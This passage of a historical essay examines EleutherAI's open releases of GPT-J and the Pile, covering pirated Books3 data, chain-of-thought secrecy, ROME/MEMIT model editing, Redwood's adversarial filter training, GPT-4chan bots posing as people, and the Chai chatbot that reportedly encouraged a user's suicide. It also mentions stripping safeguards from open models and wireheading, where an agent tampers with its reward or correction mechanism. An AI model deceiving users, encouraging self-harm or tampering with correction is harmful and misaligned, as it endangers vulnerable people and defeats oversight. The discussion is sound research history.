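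Copyright worried members much less than racism did. In the July logs they planned to use books from Library Genesis, a pirate library, and called this "yarrharr" data. One member asked whether the copyright notices at the front of the books were a problem, meaning that they might clutter the training text. Members dropped the pirated books only from the work they hoped to give the student with the cluster, because his university would not have allowed them. They guessed that OpenAI's undisclosed Books2 collection came from the same library, and proposed the name Books3 for a larger collection of their own. The published Pile has a part called Books3, which Presser assembled.

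### The prompting trick

In a 2022 interview, Leahy said EleutherAI had found "at least two capabilities advancements ahead of anyone else in the world" and kept them secret. He said one was chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and that the group later published the idea. He believed he had shown an early draft to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, who could confirm the story, but he wasn't certain it was Yudkowsky. He didn't say what the other advance was.

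The trick works because a language model does a fixed amount of computation for each piece of text it produces. If somebody asks for only the answer to 17 × 24, the model has to work out the product before it writes the first digit. If it writes out its working, it can put down 17 × 20 = 340, then 17 × 4 = 68, and then add them to get 408. The model reads each line before it continues, so it can use earlier results in later steps without any change to its weights.

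The prompting method is much harder to contain than a model because it fits in a sentence, takes almost no effort to try, and works through an API as well as on downloaded weights. It also helps the largest models most. Leading companies had little use for GPT-J, but they could have applied a new prompting method to their best models immediately. If Leahy's group really had this idea before anyone else, it had a stronger reason to keep quiet about it than about any model it trained.

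It is doubtful that Leahy's group was first. A January 2026 essay, carried by the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular), traces the readable reasoning of later AI systems to a prompting trick that anonymous users described on 4chan in late 2020. If that is right, users of the message board whose posts EleutherAI members had refused to train on also found the method, and discussed it publicly. Leahy gave no date for his group's discovery, which could have come a few months before those posts or after them.

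The publication he had in mind was probably a February 2021 paper on "prompt programming" by Laria Reynolds and Kyle McDonell, the member who later worked on the group's testing toolkit. The paper explains that some questions force a model to give its verdict in the first word, before it can work out the answer. It recommends prompts that make the model reason first, for example by starting its answer with a promise to split the problem into steps. If this was the paper, the secret lasted at most seven months, since the server opened in July 2020.

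Almost a year later, in January 2022, Jason Wei and his colleagues at Google published a paper that gave the method the name Leahy used and tested it properly. They put a few worked examples in the prompt with the reasoning written out. In the final version of the paper, this raised the score of PaLM, Google's largest language model, on a set of school maths problems from about 18 per cent to about 57. Reynolds and McDonell had published the main idea first, but Google's researchers showed how much difference it made and that it did little for small models.

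Leahy's story is believable to the extent that people around EleutherAI did understand something important well before a large company published it. But it fits badly with his written claim that EleutherAI never released "models or capabilities that would push the capabilities frontier". If chain-of-thought prompting was an advance that nobody else had, then publishing it pushed that frontier. He could answer that hobbyists had already made it public, so the paper revealed little, but in that case the months of silence hadn't protected much.

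### Keeping secrets on an open server

In 2022 somebody asked Leahy why Conjecture, his new company, would not publish its models by default. He answered that EleutherAI had run into difficulties with infohazards, and that there were obvious limits to how well anyone could contain information "in an environment that open". He still thought the group had done "an astoundingly good job" of not promoting every discovery it made.

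Risky ideas are hard to hold back when people think aloud in public channels. Someone who has one will usually describe it before noticing the risk, because they find out whether it works by asking other people to try it. By the time anyone suggests keeping it quiet, an unknown number of people have read it. Moderators can delete the message, but they can't know who has already copied it. Nobody could discipline a volunteer for using what he had read there, either. In the first week, Presser joked that he was only lurking to see when the others were on the right track, and would then copy GPT-3 himself and take the headlines.

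A server that encouraged alignment research was especially likely to have this problem. Leahy thought it "almost guaranteed" that people doing serious prosaic alignment work, which tries to align systems built with existing methods, would come across ideas that made models more capable. A model is more useful when it does what its user wants, so a partial solution to alignment may also remove a limit on what the model can do. Chain-of-thought prompting, for example, improves a model's answers and also produces written steps that people can read to see how it reached them, though those steps needn't match what the model actually computed.

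His remedy was to keep results private by default, so that people would publish only after deliberately deciding to. He didn't want to make publishing as hard as possible. This default makes sense because researchers can still publish a private result later but can never take it back once it is out. He compared the approach to wearing a seatbelt. He said people at Conjecture would decide case by case and ask alignment researchers outside the company for their opinion.

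EleutherAI couldn't easily have copied this policy without becoming a different kind of group, because newcomers joined projects by reading other people's unfinished work. Leahy also wanted Conjecture's staff to be able to ask for secrecy at "zero social capital", meaning no loss of standing with their colleagues. That would have been hard to arrange among volunteers, who had joined partly because the work was open. Public credit was most of what they got for it, so anyone who asked them to withhold a result was asking them to give up a lot.

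In his 2022 answer, Leahy also gave a better rule than the blog post's promise about a quadrillion parameters. He wrote that EleutherAI would not release a model that surpassed the state of the art. This rule would have stopped the group long before a quadrillion parameters, and it would have allowed GPT-Neo and GPT-J, which were both well below the state of the art. But he stated it a year after those releases, so it isn't good evidence of what members would have done in 2021 with a model better than GPT-3.

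Leahy told his interviewer that the wish to release everything did exist among several open-source groups that had "split off from Eleuther" or were its distant cousins. He strongly disagreed with them and thought what they were making was a bad idea. He didn't name the groups. In another reply, he described CarperAI as an independent descendant of EleutherAI, but he didn't say it was one of them.

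## Did the releases help safety research more than they added to risk?

In his 2022 interview, Leahy conceded that releasing GPT-J "may have been a mistake." He didn't think it was, but he said that people who disagreed with him weren't insane. His main evidence was that researchers had used the models. He mentioned a paper from David Bau's lab, which studies what happens inside neural networks, and the work of Redwood Research, a non-profit that runs AI safety experiments. He added that what he had learned at EleutherAI had helped him set up Conjecture, though he had learned it from training the models, not from releasing them.

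Leahy presumably picked the best examples he knew, so they are a fair test of the case for the releases.

### How a model stores a fact

Leahy got the title slightly wrong, but he seems to have meant *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022). Meng and colleagues wanted to find where a language model stores a fact, such as the location of Seattle's Space Needle, and then change the fact there. An alignment grant from the funder Open Philanthropy paid for part of the work.

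GPT-J has 28 layers. It represents each word of the input as a long list of numbers, and every layer adds to the numbers in that list. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier words, and a feed-forward module, which works on each word separately.

To find a fact, the researchers run the model three times:

1. They enter "The Space Needle is in downtown", to which the model should answer "Seattle", and record all the lists it computes.
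2. They enter the same text but add random noise to the numbers for "Space Needle". The model can no longer tell what the subject is and usually gets the answer wrong.
3. They repeat the noisy run, but at one word and one layer they put back the list from the clean run.

If "Seattle" becomes much more likely again in the third run, the restored list must carry information about the fact. Repeating this for every word and layer shows where the information is. In GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points over 1,000 facts. Restoring a single list, at the last word of the subject's name in layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of this recovery came from the feed-forward modules.

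Meng and colleagues concluded that these modules work like a lookup table. The subject's name goes in, and what the model knows about the subject comes out. If so, it should be possible to change one entry and leave the rest alone. Their method, ROME, does this by replacing a module's matrix of weights $W$ with

$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}k_*}$$

Here $k_*$ is the list of numbers that the module receives for the subject, which the researchers get by averaging over short random texts that end with the subject's name. They search for $v_*$, an output that would make the model give the new answer. Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ cancels the denominator and leaves $v_*$, so the module now returns the new fact. The matrix $C$, which they estimate from Wikipedia, describes the module's usual inputs. The formula uses $C$ to keep the change away from those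 inputs, so that it affects other facts as little as possible.

In one example, GPT-2 XL was edited to associate the physicist Pierre Curie with medicine. The edited model then wrote that he had collaborated with the physician Joseph Lister and invented the first vaccine. It still wrongly described another physicist, Robert Millikan, as working in astronomy, as it had before the edit.

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" includes a larger test with 21,919 false statements, each with rewordings and questions about similar subjects. GPT-J was tested on 2,000 of them.

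| Method | Prefers the new answer | Prefers it when the question is reworded | Still prefers the truth about similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J before editing | 16.3% | 18.6% | 83.0% |
| Retraining one layer | 100.0% | 96.6% | 10.3% |
| Retraining with a limit on how far weights can move | 99.6% | 47.9% | 78.6% |
| MEND, a separate network trained to make edits | 97.4% | 53.6% | 53.9% |
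| ROME | 99.9% | 99.1% | 78.9% |

Plain retraining taught GPT-J a false fact but ruined its answers about similar subjects. Limiting the retraining protected those answers, but then the model often didn't give the new answer when the question was reworded. ROME mostly avoided both problems.

GPT-J wasn't essential to this study, though, which gives some support to the people who had told Leahy to just use GPT-2. The researchers did their main tracing on GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI had published in 2019, and ROME worked about as well on that model (an overall score of 89.2) as on GPT-J (91.5).

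EleutherAI's models mattered more to the sequel, *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022). Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues traced 501 facts in GPT-J and found that the feed-forward modules in layers 3 to 8 were the important ones. Their method, MEMIT, spreads each change over all six layers so that it can make thousands of changes at once. After MEMIT inserted 10,000 false facts, GPT-J gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one 98.9 per cent of the time, or 88.6 per cent for reworded questions. For similar subjects, the true answer still had the higher probability 73.7 per cent of the time. ROME, which has to make its changes one by one, scored about 50 per cent on all three measures, which is chance level. MEMIT also worked on GPT-NeoX-20B, though slightly less well.

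Nobody could have used MEMIT through OpenAI's API, because the method rewrites a model's weights. The GPT-J experiments fitted on one graphics card with 48 gigabytes of memory, and MEMIT took about seven and a half hours to make 10,000 changes. But the researchers warned that somebody malicious could use the same method to put false or damaging information into a model, and nobody could stop them from doing this to an openly released one.

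### Other people's checks

Because GPT-J was public, other researchers could test these conclusions on the same model. Meng and colleagues had used tracing to decide which layers to edit, assuming that an edit should target the layers where the model stores the fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this assumption on 652 facts that GPT-J could state correctly, comparing how strongly tracing pointed to a layer with how well editing that layer worked.

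Tracing results were almost unrelated to how well edits worked. At layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits in GPT-J, the correlation was −0.13. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8 per cent. Tracing placed many facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, yet edits in layers 4 to 9 changed the model's answers. Presumably an edit can override a fact without changing the place where the model stores it.

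This counts against one of Gao's proposals from 2021. He had hoped that researchers could use interpretability tools to find a model's concept of human values and then use it. The tool in this case seemed to locate something much simpler, yet it didn't help researchers decide where to intervene. Hase and colleagues concluded that understanding how a model works may not always show people how to change its behaviour.

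Edits also do more damage as they accumulate. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that using MEMIT to change up to 2,000 facts in GPT-J, one at a time, increasingly disturbed facts that the edits were not meant to change.

These results are disappointing for anyone who hoped to correct models this way, but they are good evidence for the value of open weights. Hase did part of his work at Google, which had much larger models, and still ran the experiments on GPT-J. Outsiders could repeat the experiments, which they couldn't have done with a private model.

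### What Redwood did with GPT-Neo

Redwood's use of EleutherAI's models was simpler. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) wanted to build a system that avoids a specific kind of failure even when somebody is trying to cause it. They used injuries in stories as a harmless substitute for a catastrophe. They retrained the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo on fan fiction to add a sentence to a three-sentence excerpt, and trained another model to reject any sentence in which a character got hurt.

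Contractors then tried to write injuries that this filter would miss, and Redwood trained the filter on the ones they found. Before this training, a contractor took 20 minutes on average to find one, or 13 with a program that suggested replacement words. Afterward it took 44 minutes, or 26 with the program, so the filter was harder to fool, but people could still fool it. On ordinary stories, it missed 2 injuries out of 2,447 both before and after the training.

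GPT-Neo only supplied the sentences. GPT-2 could probably have done that, though perhaps not as well. The team used GPT-3, whose weights OpenAI had not released, to reword the contractors' examples.

The same is true of a second Redwood paper, *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022), in which people competed with language models at guessing the next word of a text. People did worse than the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo, but also worse than one of the smaller versions of GPT-2.

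Buck Shlegeris, who worked on both papers, talked Leahy out of releasing his copy of GPT-2 in 2019. Three years later, Shlegeris was doing research with models that Leahy's group had released. He may not have changed his mind, since a researcher can use a model and still wish nobody had published it.

Of Leahy's examples, Redwood could have done its work without EleutherAI, and so could Bau's group in its first study. MEMIT and the work that tested it are better examples, but they came out after the interview. By then Meta was also giving the weights of a much larger model to researchers who applied. The releases did help safety research, mostly by giving small groups a convenient model larger than GPT-2 that anyone could use.

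### The bots on 4chan

In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, who explains AI papers on YouTube, used GPT-J to do almost exactly what Leahy had once joked about, setting a 4chan model loose on 4chan.

Kilcher retrained the model on posts from /pol/, a 4chan board where many users are openly racist, and had bots post its output there as if they were people. Andrey Kurenkov, a doctoral student who reviewed the affair for The Gradient (2022), reports that the bots wrote 15,000 posts in one day and more than 30,000 in total. Users soon noticed, because the bots were posting everywhere. EleutherAI had kept 4chan out of the Pile, but Kilcher could easily train the model on it afterwards with a dataset somebody else had published.

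He also put the new model, GPT-4chan, on Hugging Face for anyone to download. The site first restricted access and then removed the model. By then people had downloaded it more than 1,400 times, and several of them were offering copies elsewhere. Hundreds of researchers and developers later signed a statement condemning what Kilcher had done.

Lauren Oakden-Rayner, an AI safety researcher, said that no ethics board would have approved the experiment. Kilcher called it a prank and asked her for a concrete example of harm, or at least of a likely harm that nobody could have caused with GPT-2 or GPT-J. Kurenkov thought this was absurd. He compared it to publishing a kit for spreading malware and pointing out a few days later that nobody had demonstrated any damage. He argued that GPT-4chan saved people work because it was already good at producing hate speech. He accepted that researchers might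 use it to study how to detect such speech, but said Kilcher could have asked them to email him for a copy.

Kurenkov was right about Kilcher, but Kilcher's defence is awkward for EleutherAI. If GPT-4chan added little to what people could already do with GPT-J, then EleutherAI had already given them most of what they needed by releasing GPT-J. OpenAI could have closed Kilcher's account if he had tried the same thing through its API, but EleutherAI had no way to stop him, and Hugging Face could only delete its own copy of GPT-4chan.

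The known damage was still small. The bots posted hateful messages for a few days on a board that was already hateful, and Kurenkov's article reports no case of anyone using the downloaded copies against a particular person. Such cases could have gone unreported, because a person who receives automated abuse has no way of knowing which model wrote it.

### The chatbot called Eliza

In a much more serious case, which became public in 2023, a Belgian man in his thirties died by suicide after six weeks of conversation with Eliza, a chatbot in an app called Chai. His widow gave the chat logs to the newspaper La Libre and said that without Eliza "he would still be here". According to Vice's retelling, *'He Would Still Be Here'* (2023), he had become very anxious about climate change and withdrawn from his family and friends. The chatbot expressed love and jealousy, told him that his wife and children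 were dead, and, according to the widow, encouraged him to kill himself.

The Brussels Times' *Belgian man dies by suicide following exchanges with ChatGPT* (2023) has the wrong product in its headline but names GPT-J in the text. Chai's founders confirmed that they had started from GPT-J. They had then retrained it repeatedly, partly with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers people like. One of them, Thomas Rianlan, told Vice that it "wouldn't be accurate to blame EleutherAI's model", because his own company had made the chatbot more emotional, fun and engaging.

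This reply is fair but incomplete. Chai had trained for the behaviour that seems to have drawn the man in. Alignment researchers had developed the feedback method to make models do what people want, and Chai used it to keep users talking. The company also chose the safeguards. After the death it added a feature that shows a suicide hotline, but reporters testing the app could still get it to produce very harmful answers.

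Nobody can know whether the man would have lived without the chatbot. The public evidence consists of his widow's account and the logs she supplied, and he was already in distress when he began using it. EleutherAI had released GPT-J free and without conditions, so Chai could build a companion app on it, for what the company said were 5 million users, without a supplier that could impose rules or cut it off. By 2023 Chai could have found another open model, so keeping GPT-J private might only have delayed the app. EleutherAI's blog post about releasing models had discussed propaganda and superhuman AI, but not the risk that a chatbot could harm a user in distress.

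### What companies did with the Pile

Storytelling and chatbot companies built products on EleutherAI's models. The companies that trained the largest models did not need GPT-J, but they could use the Pile.

Meta used part of the Pile to train OPT-175B. Microsoft and Nvidia drew heavily on it for Megatron-Turing NLG, a 530-billion-parameter model announced in October 2021 that was about three times the size of GPT-3. In 2023 Meta trained its first LLaMA models partly on Books3, the collection of pirated books that Presser had assembled.

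The Pile was useful even to companies with better models than EleutherAI's, which doesn't fit well with the argument that EleutherAI was too far behind to help anyone at the frontier. These companies could have collected the text themselves, as OpenAI had, so the Pile probably saved them weeks rather than making their models possible. It also helped researchers, because someone with both a model and its training text can check whether the model worked out an answer or copied it from that text.

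### Trazzi's estimate

Michaël Trazzi, who interviewed Leahy in 2022, tried to add up the effects of EleutherAI's work in a LessWrong comment. His unit was the harm done by publishing the GPT-3 paper, so −1 means as bad as that paper and +1 means enough good to cancel it. For each effect, he gave a range that he thought had an 80 per cent chance of containing the true value.

| Effect | Low | High |
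|---|---|---|
| Publishing the Pile | −0.4 | −0.1 |
| Making machine-learning researchers more interested in scaling | −0.1 | −0.025 |
| Harm from models that people might later release with the same infrastructure | −1 | −0.1 |
| Publishing GPT-J | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| *Models, data and scaling together* | *−1.9* | *−0.025* |
| Making machine-learning researchers more interested in alignment | 0.2 | 1 |
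| Four of five core members moving to alignment work | 0.25 | 1 |
| Making alignment researchers more interested in prosaic alignment | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Creating a space where both groups talk and alignment has high status | 0.35 | 0.8 |
| *People and community together* | *0.9* | *3.3* |
| **Total** | **−1** | **3.275** |

Trazzi gave only the total, from −1 to 3.275, not the two subtotals, and called EleutherAI's effect "plausibly net good". That favourable result depends entirely on the community subtotal, because the lines about models, data and scaling add up to a loss even at their most optimistic values. His range for GPT-J, which takes into account the work of researchers like those at Redwood, has a midpoint of −0.1.

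Trazzi knew that one can't properly add up ranges like this. Adding the ends is correct only if all eight guesses are wrong in the same direction at once. Suppose instead that they are independent, and that each follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on the middle of its range. The middles add up to 1.1375. The widths partly cancel, because some guesses will be too high and others too low. To combine them, one squares half the width of each range, adds the squares and takes the square root:

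$$\sqrt{0.15^2+0.0375^2+0.45^2+0.3^2+0.4^2+0.375^2+0.2^2+0.225^2}\approx 0.84$$

The total is then 1.14, with an 80 per cent range of about 0.30 to 1.98. That range no longer includes zero, and the estimated chance that EleutherAI did more good than harm is about 96 per cent.

The second calculation looks much more certain only because it treats the guesses as independent, which they aren't. For example, if Trazzi overestimated the value of getting someone interested in alignment, he overestimated it in several lines.

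He may also have counted the same effect twice. A professor who comes to the server to talk about scaling and leaves worried about alignment belongs in both the line about machine-learning researchers and the line about the space where this happened. Without the line about the space, the second calculation gives −0.25 to 1.37, so the total could again be negative.

The bigger problem is that all sixteen numbers are guesses. Nobody has measured the harm done by the GPT-3 paper, so nobody can say how many such papers a change of career is worth. The guesses also aren't independent of Leahy. Trazzi had just spent three hours talking to him and many more editing the recording, and what he says about the professors and the four core members comes from Leahy's own account. Trazzi's estimate is a useful list of what to consider, and it shows where a well-informed sympathiser thought the benefits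 lay, but it can't establish whether EleutherAI did more good than harm.

If Trazzi's numbers were right, the best outcome would have been the same server without the releases. That may not have been possible, since people joined to build an open GPT-3, and Leahy thought machine-learning researchers listened to the group because it trained models. But the volunteers could have trained a model and talked about alignment without publishing the weights, though it's hard to say how many would have left.

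### Ofer's objection

In the same comment, Trazzi excused Leahy because the project was already under way. Ofer replied that Trazzi had described "an important, general class of dynamics" that can contribute to man-made risks to humanity's survival.

Ofer's reply also bears on Trazzi's table, where the largest possible loss, down to −1, is for models that people might release later. If a project gathers so much momentum that its leaders feel unable to stop, then inviting the first volunteers already carries the risk of that loss. Each release can look harmless compared with the one before it, without anyone having to decide whether the whole series is a good idea.

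Ofer also worried about people in the safety community who take such steps on their own judgement, either spreading capabilities or founding companies to build advanced AI. Trazzi replied that Conjecture wasn't that kind of company and that its founders had talked to others in the community before starting it. This answers the complaint about Conjecture but not the one about GPT-J. EleutherAI's members had discussed their releases at length with each other, and almost all of them had joined because they wanted releases.

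### Do the same arguments work in 2026?

In early 2022, EleutherAI argued that releasing its models added little danger because they were far behind the best ones, and that safety researchers needed models to study. Its models were far behind at the time. Even researchers who applied to Meta had to wait almost two years after the GPT-3 paper for the weights of a full-sized equivalent.

The gap is now much smaller. Epoch AI (2026), a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reported in May that the best open models had been an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January, based on an index that combines many tests. The difference was 8 points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier measured a gap of three months and 7 points, and its publication *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the gap as widening slightly since October 2025.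 The real gap may be larger than the index suggests, because developers can train their models to do well on public tests, but it would have to be several times larger to resemble the gap of 2021.

EleutherAI offered as one reassurance that GPT-3 had been in use for a year without a catastrophe. In 2026, the developer of a typical leading open model has had about four months to observe its closed equivalent before release. During those months, the company running the closed model could block users who abused it, so a clean record is weak evidence of what will happen when nobody can block them.

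The claim that companies will soon have the technology anyway has held up better. But it was always weakest for people who can't train a model themselves, and they can now get nearly the best models for free. This matters most for skills like breaking into computers, where an attacker needs to succeed only once. After a closed model gains a dangerous skill of this kind, defenders may have only a few months to repair their systems before anyone can download a model with the same skill and remove its safeguards. Defenders can't tell from Epoch's average how long they have for a particular skill, because open models may be further behind in some skills than in others.

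The smaller gap has also helped researchers, because what they learn from an open model today is far more likely to apply to the most advanced systems than what they could learn from GPT-J in 2021. But GPT-J was one of very few models of its size that anyone could download, and now there are many. Another release helps safety research only if the new model can do something the existing ones can't, and such a model is also the most likely to add new risks.

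## Which members moved into AI safety work, and why?

All three of EleutherAI's founders took up safety work elsewhere in 2022. Connor Leahy and Sid Black started Conjecture, an alignment company in London, and Leo Gao joined OpenAI to continue his alignment research. Curtis Huebner, who posted as AI_WAIFU, stayed and became one of three people in charge when EleutherAI became an institute in 2023. Leahy cited moves like these as evidence that the server had done some good, but they also nearly ended it.

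### Why people left

After the group released GPT-NeoX-20B in February 2022, so little happened that members sometimes wondered whether EleutherAI was over. In its second retrospective, EleutherAI calls April to July 2022 its "identity crisis" and mainly blames an exodus of leaders to new employers. Members who stayed active mostly helped with other organisations' projects. People wanted to be where the work was, so more of them left, and even less work happened on the server.

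EleutherAI was badly placed to stop researchers from leaving. Many people had joined the server to watch researchers work and talk to them. A company can replace a researcher by offering someone else a salary, but EleutherAI could mostly offer contact with the same researchers who were leaving.

Leahy's explanation starts earlier, with the dull work that volunteers left undone once lockdowns ended. In his 2022 interview he gave the example of a race condition, a bug in which a program's result depends on which of its parts finishes first. Such a bug can appear in one run and vanish in the next, so finding it is slow and annoying. By late 2021, few members wanted to spend two hours on one after work.

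Money was also a factor. By 2022 anyone who had helped to train a large language model had a rare and valuable skill. EleutherAI says it was teaching members skills worth "hundreds of thousands of dollars per year" and then asking them to work for free. Stella Biderman concluded, as Leahy had, that the group was too chaotic to keep its people. When EleutherAI announced the institute in March 2023, it added that most contributors couldn't keep doing research on top of a forty-hour week.

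The two accounts fit together. Leahy was already frustrated in the autumn of 2021, before the group had finished training GPT-NeoX-20B and about half a year before the lull. So the work left undone helped drive him out, and the loss of leaders then caused the lull on the server.

EleutherAI's original goal of publishing a model like GPT-3 was also becoming less urgent. GPT-NeoX-20B was the largest freely available language model when it came out, but by the end of 2022 it was tied for sixth with two others, and the largest was as big as GPT-3. EleutherAI sees this as good news, because members could study models instead of training them for other people. But volunteers who had joined because nobody else would publish such a model now had less reason to contribute.

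### Conjecture

Leahy had thought about starting a company early on but put the idea aside to concentrate on EleutherAI's open-source work. In September or October 2021 Nat Friedman, then head of GitHub, wrote to EleutherAI offering to help, and he later donated money. When the two met for coffee in Germany, where Leahy lived, Friedman asked whether Leahy had considered starting a company and invited him to the San Francisco Bay Area, where Leahy could also approach funders of safety research. The company, Conjecture, launched in March 2022 by EleutherAI's account and announced itself on 8 April (Conjecture, 2022). The announcement named Leahy, Black and Gabriel Alfour as founders and listed Friedman, Andrej Karpathy and Sam Bankman-Fried among the investors. It said the founders and early staff were mostly EleutherAI alumni and formerly independent researchers. Conjecture would not publish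 its models by default, though Leahy said EleutherAI would continue its open-source work.

Alfour, the least familiar of the founders, had trained in theoretical computer science, developed a programming language and started a cryptocurrency consultancy in France. According to a July 2025 podcast biography, collected in ivy.fm's *Podcast appearances and mentions of connor leahy*, he had expected AI to speed up technological progress but became worried about catastrophe after using GPT-3. He studied AI to work on the problem, then joined EleutherAI, where he met Leahy.

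Leahy wanted Conjecture to be a company because he thought a company could hire more easily and would not depend on donors forever. He believed that models like GPT-3 already made many profitable products possible, most of them boring business software, so Conjecture could earn money without advancing the state of the art. The worry is that a safety company with products to sell will eventually want better models to put in them. One commenter on the interview replied that being a non-profit wouldn't necessarily help, because he had worked at a non-profit in the American defence industry that was under the same pressure to maximise revenue as the companies it competed with. But he was assuming that none of Conjecture's investors would press it for profits, and they included venture capitalists, who put in about $10 million and usually do press for profits.

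Leahy also wanted to act quickly. He said that no other alignment organisation was fully committed to the possibility that powerful AI would arrive within five years, or by about 2027. He thought even a 30 per cent chance was enough to act on, because such a short deadline called for work that nobody was doing. He thought the problem could be solved in a hundred years but probably not in five. "I expect to die," he said. "I expect this not to work out." He planned to try anyway and to have a good time with his friends along the way.

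At first Conjecture tried many kinds of research at once. Leahy wanted to use its money to build teams that pursued different ideas, so that one mistaken assumption wouldn't undermine them all. The company began with its three founders and five employees in a cramped rented office. By the time of EleutherAI's second retrospective, it had 18 full-time staff and ran Refine, a programme for new alignment researchers. Much of its own work was on interpretability, including polysemanticity, where a single neuron responds to several unrelated things, which makes the neuron hard to interpret. A single forum post had brought in so many good applicants that Leahy was soon short of money to employ them.

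The results were more modest than the staff numbers suggest. A commenter who considered Leahy a colleague later wrote that only a few of Conjecture's public posts had the quality and novelty they had expected from the team. They weren't sure whether to blame the secrecy policy, the usual start-up problems or the difficulty of the research. When a company doesn't publish by default, outsiders can't tell whether it is withholding good work or has little to show.

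### Leahy turns to politics

In 2022 Leahy found people who worked on advanced AI "overwhelmingly very reasonable", and he was pleased that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, answered his messages. Over the following year he put less trust in talking with them. In March 2023 he signed an open letter that asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. By that November, when he attended the first international AI Safety Summit, he was accusing the big companies of trying to escape government oversight.

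Conjecture's research changed too. In June 2023 the podcast Clearer Thinking (2023) described its aim as AI systems that are "boundable and corrigible", meaning that people can limit what the systems do and correct them when they go wrong. In October 2024 Leahy, Alfour and three co-authors published *The Compendium*, which argues at length that the race to build advanced AI could end in human extinction. They wrote it for readers with no technical background, which makes sense if they no longer expected researchers to solve the problem in time.

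In March 2026 Leahy announced that the Conjecture project was ending and that he would become US director of ControlAI, a non-profit he had previously advised. Alfour was also advising it by July 2025. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* calls for a ban on developing AI systems far more capable than people. In Nonzero's *The Ideology Behind AI* (July 2026), Leahy argued against every attempt to build such systems.

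His current views leave little room for openly releasing the most capable models. IBTimes UK's *AI Whistleblower Warns Superintelligence Could Overtake Human Control by 2027* reports that he wants stronger oversight of advanced AI and compares the technology to nuclear weapons, which governments control strictly. A government that took the comparison seriously would be unlikely to let anyone publish the weights of such models, though it might not object to the release of one as weak as GPT-J.

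He may also have become warier of publishing safety research. A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum claimed in June 2024 that Leahy had "even begged people to stop publishing interpretability research", according to a copy of the post on ivy.fm. The claim is second-hand, and it suited the writer's argument that people should move from alignment research into politics. If it is accurate, Leahy's view had changed considerably since 2022, when he expected Conjecture to publish most or perhaps all of its interpretability work and defended the release of GPT-J by pointing to the interpretability papers that other people had written with it.

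### Gao goes to OpenAI

In EleutherAI's first week, Gao described it as a version of OpenAI that was actually open. Two years later he joined OpenAI. EleutherAI says he did so to continue his own alignment research agenda and that he still took part in alignment discussions on the server.

His 2021 post on scaling suggests one reason he might have wanted to go, and a salary was presumably another. He thought it fairly likely that models learn to reason well only at sizes far beyond GPT-3's. If so, researchers can't learn much about the dangerous stage from a model with 20 billion parameters. They need to work where people are building the largest models, which in 2022 meant a company with far more computing power than volunteers could borrow.

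Safety researchers disagree about whether an alignment researcher at OpenAI makes the company safer or helps it build stronger models faster. Leahy thought that work on making existing models more aligned nearly always made them more capable too. But he evidently counted Gao as having moved into alignment, since it is hard to find four people who did so without including Gao.

### Huebner stays

In March 2023 EleutherAI announced that Biderman, Huebner and Shivanshu Purohit would run the new institute and that Leahy and Black were formally stepping down as leaders. Leahy and Black had launched Conjecture a year earlier. Leahy wrote that he was "now needed elsewhere" because the alignment problem was still far from solved. He kept some influence over EleutherAI by joining the institute's board of directors, though he had decided not to copy the group's openness.

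Huebner was, if anything, gloomier than Leahy. In the 2022 interview, Leahy said that people like Huebner (AI_WAIFU) could be understood as giving no value to futures in which humanity fails to align AI. Leahy preferred to give partial credit for getting close, which he thought was a healthier way to live with bad odds. He compared this to training an AI system by rewarding small steps towards a goal, because the system would otherwise almost never reach the goal and so would learn nothing. This description of Huebner's view is Leahy's, but the catgirl proposal from the same year also shows Huebner thinking hard about what an agent should value.

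EleutherAI acknowledges that so many of its alignment researchers had left for Conjecture and OpenAI that it was "not in a good position" to do alignment research outside interpretability. It began rebuilding that work in the second half of 2022. One new project, Alignment-Minetest, studied a flaw in the standard picture of how an AI agent learns.

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error. The learning system, or agent, is part of its environment, although textbooks draw the two as separate boxes. Its reward comes from a mechanism in that environment, which the agent might be able to reach. For example, a robot that earns a point whenever a counter registers a clean plate can wash plates or learn to press the counter. Researchers call the second strategy wireheading. An AI system may likewise be able to interfere with any mechanism that people install to correct it after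 it is in use.

Members planned to modify Minetest, an open-source game in which players dig up and place blocks, and watch for this sort of behaviour. A game suits this because researchers can put the reward mechanism inside the world, where the agent can tamper with it without harming anyone. The project was much closer to the old worries about AI than most of what members had produced in the server's first year.

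### Did four out of five go into alignment?

Leahy claimed in 2022 that four of the "five core people" who changed jobs as a direct result of EleutherAI went into alignment. He didn't name them, but we can guess who they were from the known departures.

| Person | New job in 2022 | Alignment work? | Worried about AI before joining? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connor Leahy | Co-founded Conjecture | Yes | Yes, by 2019 |
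| Sid Black | Co-founded Conjecture | Yes | Unclear |
| Leo Gao | OpenAI | Yes | Apparently |
| Gabriel Alfour | Co-founded Conjecture | Yes | Yes, after using GPT-3 |
| Ben Wang | OpenAI, on language models | No | Unknown |

This gives four out of five, but Alfour may not belong on the list. When EleutherAI announced its institute, it named only Leahy and Black as founders of Conjecture, which is odd if members thought of Alfour as one of the core. Leahy may have meant another early Conjecture employee. He can't have meant the jobs that Huebner and Purohit took at the institute, because it didn't exist yet.

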